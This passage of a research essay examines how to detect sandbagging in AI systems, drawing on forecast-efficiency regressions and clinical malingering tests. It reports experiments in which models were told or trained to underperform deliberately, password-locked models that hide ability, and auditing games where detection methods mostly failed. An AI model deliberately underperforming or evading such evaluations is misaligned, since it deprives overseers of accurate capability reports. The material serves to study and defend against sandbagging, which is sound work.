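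Random noise would produce this pattern, however. Suppose everyone knows the same best forecast and adds independent noise when answering. The previous average minus a forecaster's own previous answer is then that forecaster's old noise with the sign reversed. The regression gives β₁ = −κ and β₂ = +κ, where κ is the variance of the noise divided by the combined variance of the noise and the news. For prices across the whole economy, the estimates were −0.68 and +0.81, so noise could account for much of the pattern. It can't easily account for all of it, because β₂ was further from zero than β₁ in nearly every series, and clearly so in several. Gemmi and Valchev obtained similar results after removing outliers more strictly, but this would not remove everyday noise.

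Their best evidence compares forecasters with different incentives. Staff at the Federal Reserve forecast many of the same series for internal use, and the Fed publishes their forecasts only after five years, so the staff gain little by standing out. In the same regression, β₂ for nominal output growth was −0.03 for the Fed and 0.75 for the survey. Most other series gave similar results, except consumer prices, where the Fed's β₂ was 1.11 with a standard error of 0.39, and two kinds of government spending. But the two groups differ in more than their incentives. The Fed's staff work together on one forecast, which may contain less noise than one person's answer, and they may also be less overconfident.

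A better test would keep the forecaster the same and change the incentive. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) comes close to this by comparing stock analysts' buy or sell recommendations, which small investors tend to follow, with their earnings forecasts, which large investors pay more attention to. An analyst who is genuinely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that many analysts paired overly positive recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, especially where their incentives conflicted with those of small investors. An honest mistake about the company would not explain why analysts gave the two audiences different messages.

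In the laboratory, researchers can set the incentive. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani varied what people could gain by misreporting a private signal. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

### A paired test for an AI system

A tester can ask an AI system for a forecast from the same project file in two separate sessions, adding to one prompt a reason to underperform, such as a statement that systems scoring above a threshold will be retrained. *Propensities Please* (2026) similarly asks data-analysis questions with and without a note that a high score will count as a sign of dangerous capability.

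Write f⁰ for the forecast under the plain prompt and f¹ for the forecast under the incentive. Both refer to the same project, so they have the same outcome y, and the difference between their errors is

(y − f¹) − (y − f⁰) = f⁰ − f¹

The outcome cancels. The tester can therefore run an efficiency regression on the difference between the reports,

f⁰ − f¹ = c + δ_d · z + ε

and the slope δ_d equals the slope that the errors would have under the incentive minus the slope they would have without it. If the system answers 0.6 and 0.4 under the plain prompt but 0.5 every time under the incentive, the difference is +0.1 with a warning and −0.1 without, so δ_d = 0.2. The tester learns this before any project has finished.

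The added sentence must not carry information about the project. A threat to retrain the system is suitable because it is unrelated to whether a supplier will deliver. "An auditor will review this project" might be informative, since auditors often pick projects that are in trouble. If the sentence is uninformative, any systematic difference between the reports made with and without it means that at least one report was not the conditional mean, as with the judges that read about the consequences of their scores.

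As with simulated projects, removing the randomness of outcomes greatly reduces the sample needed. If each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two answers has a variance of 0.02. For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual formula gives:

| What the system does under the incentive | δ_d | Projects needed, comparing reports | Projects needed, using outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
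| Drops the warning in every file | 0.2 | 16 | 190 |
| Gives the warning half its proper weight | 0.1 | 63 | 750 |
| Drops the warning in one file in ten | 0.02 | 1,640 | 19,000 |

The tester doesn't have to guess which signal the system will drop. Two answers to the same prompt differ only by noise, so if answers to different prompts have a larger average squared difference, the incentive has changed something. The regression then helps to identify what changed. Deleting warnings at random under both prompts would show whether the change concerns the warning itself or something that tends to accompany it.

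Outcomes are necessary only to find out which report was worse. The tester can regress

y − f¹ = a + w(f⁰ − f¹) + ε

w is 1 if the plain report is the conditional mean, and 0 if the report under the incentive is the conditional mean. Noise in the answers moves w towards one half. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would lower w from 1 to 0.67, but averaging ten answers to each prompt would raise it to 0.92. Even without noise in the answers, this step needs about 190 resolved projects, as many as the ordinary test.

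The "sandbagged" forecasts could be better or worse than the others. They will be better if the system is overconfident under the plain prompt and the threat makes it more cautious.

### Changes that need no motive

The added sentence may change the forecast for reasons other than a wish to do badly. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave a 20-billion-parameter model the same mathematics problems under a framing that rewarded caution and one that rewarded confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of its answers under the cautious framing and 4.2% under the confident one. At a medium level of reasoning, accuracy was the same under both framings. At a high level, it was 79% under the cautious framing and 67% under the confident one, but that is a difference of only three answers, with 24 runs per framing.

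Incentives to do well have also had small effects. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly, with and without pretend bets on the result. They were right 81.5% of the time with the bets and 79.1% without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Hedging alone can produce a slope in the paired regression. If the threat makes the system move every forecast halfway to 0.5, δ_d is 0.1 for the warning. But hedging weakens every signal in proportion, including missed deadlines and bad weather, while a system that drops only the warning leaves the other signals unchanged. The tester can distinguish the two by adding the plain forecast to the regression as a second explanatory variable. This forecast should come from a separate run, because the noise in f⁰ would otherwise appear on both sides of the regression.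 A proportional change doesn't rule out a motive, since hedging is also an easy way to underperform.

Further prompts can narrow the possibilities. *Below-Chance Blindness* used several alongside its instruction to underperform. One asked the model to answer as a struggling student, and another warned that this was a high-stakes test whose answers would be closely checked for errors, without asking for worse answers. For the late projects, a useful set would be:

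| Added to the plain prompt | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A neutral note of the same length about the evaluation | Any extra text changes the answer |
| A warning that reviewers will check every answer closely | Pressure makes the system cautious |
| A statement that squared error determines the score | The system was unsure what to report |
| A threat to retrain systems that score *below* the threshold | Any mention of retraining changes the answer |

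The last prompt is the most informative because it differs from the original threat by a single word. Suppose that mentioning retraining shifts the forecast by s whatever the threshold, and that a wish to avoid retraining shifts it by a further g only when high scores would lead to retraining. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes s and leaves g. If the system drops the warning only when accuracy would get it retrained, clumsy reading of the prompt is a poor explanation. The system could still be following what it takes to be a hint from the tester, which would be deliberate but not a sign that it has aims of its own.

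Even then, the system may have put in less effort under the threat and never reached 0.6, rather than working out 0.6 and reporting 0.5. The framings in *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* changed the length of the model's hidden reasoning by almost 550 characters, so incentives can affect the reasoning as well as the report. A probe trained on files without warnings, then applied to the system's internal states under the threat, could help show whether the system reached 0.6.

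A finding of no difference is harder to interpret, because the system may not have understood what it stood to gain. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) let models choose how to report the factors behind an answer, under different rules for auditing the reports. When the prompt stated the expected payoff of each choice, the models almost always picked the one with the highest payoff, whether that meant hiding the factors or reporting them truthfully. When they had to infer the payoffs from a description of the rule, they did so much less reliably. A tester who wants a negative result to be informative should therefore state the consequences, although a very explicit threat begins to resemble an instruction.

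The system may also withhold under both prompts, perhaps because it treats any list of forecasting questions as a test. It then answers 0.5 each time, so the two reports agree and the tester has only the errors as evidence.

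## What do sandbagging experiments show about error patterns?

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient may be withholding answers on every test and the errors are the only evidence. For example, a person who claims memory loss after an accident might deliberately do badly on a memory test to win compensation. Psychologists call this malingering and look for it with symptom validity tests, which are the closest existing equivalent to an efficiency test for sandbagging.

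### Scores below chance

In a typical symptom validity test, the person has to pick the right answer from a fixed set, such as which of two pictures they saw earlier. Someone who remembers nothing will guess and get about half right. A much lower score suggests that the person recognized the right pictures and avoided them. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

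On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The chance of getting 17 or fewer right is 3.8%, and the chance of 18 or fewer is 6.3%, so a score of 17 or fewer is below chance at the 5% level. A guesser gets 10 or fewer right about once in 7,000 tests.

To write this as an efficiency regression, treat each option as a separate forecast. Let y be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the other three, and let f be 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the rest. Someone with 10 right answers chose 10% of the correct options and 30% of the wrong ones (90 out of 300). The average error is then +0.9 on correct options and −0.3 on wrong ones, so the slope of the error on y is 1.2. In general, if p is the share of right answers,

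slope = (1 − p) + (1 − p)/3 = 4(1 − p)/3

The slope is 0 for someone who is always right, 1 for someone who guesses and 1.33 for someone who is always wrong. A slope between 0 and 1 could reflect either withholding or ignorance. But a slope reliably above 1 rules out plain ignorance, because a person with no information about the correct option can't systematically avoid it.

An honest but misinformed test taker can also score below chance, by choosing tempting wrong options or confusing the labels. Memory tests reduce this risk by using wrong options that don't stand out.

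The test also misses many people who are faking. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that it catches 40% to 60% of malingerers in laboratory studies and clears about 95% of people with genuine impairments. Around 40% of participants say they avoided the correct answers, and 45% to 50% say they mixed right and wrong ones. The same limit applies to an AI system. If it knows 40 of the 100 answers, avoids those and guesses the rest, it will score 17 or fewer about 77% of the time. If it knows 90 and deliberately misses half of them, it will score about 47 and pass easily.

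Clinicians often use a higher threshold for this reason. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a memory test with 50 two-option items on which a score of 45 or less is grounds for suspicion. To set such a threshold, clinicians need to know how well people with real impairments score. To set one for an AI system, a tester would need to know how a genuinely weaker model would score.

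### Small models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Jon-Paul Cacioli tried the clinical test on three small language models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, first with ordinary instructions and then after being told to underperform, as if it were a much weaker model. Guessing would get 10% of the questions right.

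When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to 61–89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama did get worse, but it did so by favouring the middle of the list. It answered E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

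When Cacioli instead asked for the option least likely to be correct, two models scored below chance, the pattern that clinicians look for. Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0%. Both models could therefore avoid correct answers, but the instruction to "deliberately underperform" had not led them to do so. Llama did not score clearly below chance under any of the instructions.

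Each question always listed its options in the same order, so Llama might have chosen E and F because of the answers listed there rather than their positions. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, using the same three models and the same 2,000 questions. He shifted all the options in a question by the same random number of places, moving any that passed the end back to the start. Each model answered every question four times, with and without the instruction to underperform in both the original and shifted orders, for 24,000 answers in total.

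Only Llama's accuracy dropped substantially, from 38.0% to 21.7%. Its preference for certain letters hardly changed when the options moved:

| Letter | Share of Llama's answers, original order | Share after moving the options |
|---|---|---|
| E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| G | 12.1% | 12.8% |

The results for single questions were less clear. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for concluding that it followed position. It chose the same content at its new letter on 19.7%. If Llama had drawn letters at random with the frequencies in the table, these figures would have been about 31% and 8%, so the options' content still influenced its answers.

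### Position and knowledge as explanatory variables

Llama's errors were highly predictable from the letter, but not from the correct answer. If each letter was correct for a tenth of the questions after the move, Llama's average error on option E was 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40, because it chose E about half the time. With ten options, the slope on the correct answer is 10(1 − p)/9, where p is accuracy. This slope was 0.69 under ordinary instructions and 0.87 under the instruction to underperform. It would have been above 1 if Llama had been avoiding correct answers.

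Some of Llama's knowledge was still influencing its answers in the honest direction. Llama chose E on 72.1% of the questions where E was correct, which implies that it chose E on about 47% of the questions where it was wrong.

A regression on the letter detects this kind of underperformance, but it doesn't show that the model knew any answers, because a model that knew none could also choose E half the time. The evidence of knowledge comes from comparing this result with the same model's score under ordinary instructions, which was 38.0%. Many models also favour certain letters when they aren't sandbagging. In Cacioli's first study, Phi answered J 18.8% of the time before he asked it to underperform.

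Leaving the letter out of the regression can cause a false alarm as well. If a test has 100 questions and the correct answer is E for only three of them, a model that always answers E will get 3% right without avoiding anything. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, give the general rule. If a model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, its expected accuracy is

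E[accuracy] = Σ p_c · q_c

where p_c is the share of questions whose correct answer is letter c and q_c is the share of the model's answers that are c. The sum can't be lower than the smallest p_c, so a tester should compare the score with that figure instead of with one divided by the number of options.

A tester can also look for variables that would matter only to someone who is pretending. Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green colour blindness while picking the green square from a red and green pair 100 times. They analysed the 73 students who mixed right and wrong answers. In the standard version of the test, these students' total scores were no lower than chance. For 36 of the 73, they varied how faint the squares were. Faintness makes no difference to a person who can't tell the colours apart, but it correlated significantly with giving the right answer for 27.8% of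 these students, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. Some students did better on faint squares and others did worse, so a single regression on all their answers could have missed the pattern.

### Larger models and trained models

Cacioli suggested that more capable models might avoid correct answers where small ones had not. Gan and colleagues found that some do. They gave Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 250 four-option questions and asked them to perform at a stated percentage of their ability:

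| Requested level | Claude Opus 5, share right | Gemini 3.1 Pro, share right |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | – |

The smallest p_c for these questions was 23.7%, so both models' lowest scores show that they used their knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them. At a score of 1.2%, the slope on the correct answer is 1.32, close to its maximum. Claude's score of 22.4% is not evidence of avoidance, because a guesser's score on 250 questions has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

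The clinical test would therefore catch these models only when they underperform drastically. It would also have missed GPT-5.6's underperformance when Gan and colleagues asked it to answer as a beginner. The model's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, which is still above chance, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters.

Gan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate a weaker one, and could adjust how strongly the training affected its answers. As they increased the strength, the model answered D more often. At the highest strength, 97% of its new errors were D answers, and it got 23.7% of questions right, exactly the share whose correct answer was D. The same procedure made two Llama models favour A.

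Question difficulty was another useful explanatory variable. At a setting where the trained model was about as accurate overall as the weaker one, it got 41% of the hardest third of questions right, compared with 15% for the weaker model, but did slightly worse than the weaker model on the easiest third. A regression of correctness on difficulty would therefore have a flatter slope for the trained model. The two models' errors were much more alike on tasks that required calling software tools, where there were no answer letters to favour.

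### The auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were underperforming and on which tasks. The tasks included coding, science questions and computer security challenges. The UK AI Security Institute led the project, which included researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation.

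Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that the first team had trained to answer like a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on the security challenges. The other three models were benign, though two had harmless quirks. The password is a cue whose effect appears in the product of cue and signal, but the auditors didn't know what the password was and so could not include it in a regression.

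The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and run probes on internal states. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. These are the probabilities they gave that each model was underperforming:

| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforming | 93% | 49% |
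| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. The auditors may have exaggerated the probabilities they stated, since the rules required at least 90% for a successful detection. In an earlier trial with simpler models, they caught one of two underperforming models, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms.

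Many of the false alarms came from reading the answers. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The auditors were using Llama-3.1-8B itself as their trusted example of an honest weak model, but they expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. A tester makes the same error in an efficiency test by assuming that a forecaster had a signal it lacked.

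Changing the prompt was no more reliable. It raised Oak's score on the security challenges by 8 percentage points, which led the auditors to correctly suspect Oak, but various prompts raised the benign models' scores by similar amounts. Probes for deception gave high readings on Cedar across many tasks. They also reacted to harmless quirks in other models and did not work on Oak, so the auditors did not rely on them.

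The most successful method was to train a model on one correct example of the task and see how much it improved. This restored Cedar's full performance. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's security challenges, but when it was tested later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The password raised the score by only 13, so much of the 35-point gain was probably ordinary learning and not recovered ability. Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it.

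After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the models' weights, a method from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024). The best score with noise averaged 9.4% above the normal score on tasks where a model was underperforming and 3.8% above it on tasks where the model performed well. The gap was too small and inconsistent to identify the underperforming models reliably.

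Asking models directly whether they are sandbagging can also cause false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model from which Cedar and Oak were made, wrongly answered yes to three of 11 such questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes to six, and three other ordinary models to none.

These results show that skilled auditors with full access to a model can get most of their verdicts wrong. The main game had only five models and one team of auditors, so it was too small to estimate a detection rate for any method.

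### How realistic the models are

All of these models underperformed because someone had told or trained them to. For the instructed models, the pattern of errors depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. GPT-5.6 did much worse when asked to play a beginner, but its accuracy did not fall when Gan and colleagues asked it to imitate a weak model. A model that underperformed without being told or trained to would have no such wording to follow, so these experiments show only which error patterns are possible, not which one to expect.

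Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about when or how to do it. A model without that training might have to work this out, and could leave evidence in its written reasoning. It could also adapt to attempts to restore its performance, so training on one correct example may work less well on it than it did on Cedar.

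Psychologists have a similar worry about their own experiments. *A Laboratory Word Memory Test Analogue Differentiates Intentional Feigning from True Responding* warns that students who fake an impairment for a study may behave differently from people in a lawsuit, who have more at stake and may have had professional coaching. The students had read that many people with brain injuries get 40% to 60% of the items right and that too many errors would look suspicious. Their average accuracy was between 57% and 78%, so testing for scores below chance would have been of little use.

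Experiments that give a model a reason to underperform, instead of an instruction, are closer to the case of a model withholding information without being told to. In *Propensities Please*, the model reads that it has answered ten questions correctly so far and that any model with more than ten right answers will lose some of its capabilities. But the prompt also states that the model needs a low score to remain deployed, and the model could take this as a hint about what the researchers want.

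### The missing experiment

A search of arXiv found no study that applied an efficiency regression, which regresses forecast errors on information the forecaster had, to a sandbagging model. Cacioli lists five approaches to detecting sandbagging: adding noise to the weights, monitoring written reasoning, probing internal states, comparing accuracy with that of weaker models, and applying a statistical test to sequences of behaviour, which nobody had yet tried in practice. None of them is an efficiency regression. Taylor and colleagues say they did not investigate methods based on calibration.

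The models from the auditing games are public, so a tester could start with Cedar and run the paired test on project files, varying the password instead of the incentive. Cedar's training did not cover this kind of forecasting, so the tester should first check that the password improves its Brier score. If it does, the tester could then show a colleague the forecasts without revealing which were made with the password, and see whether the colleague can identify the worse ones from their errors alone.
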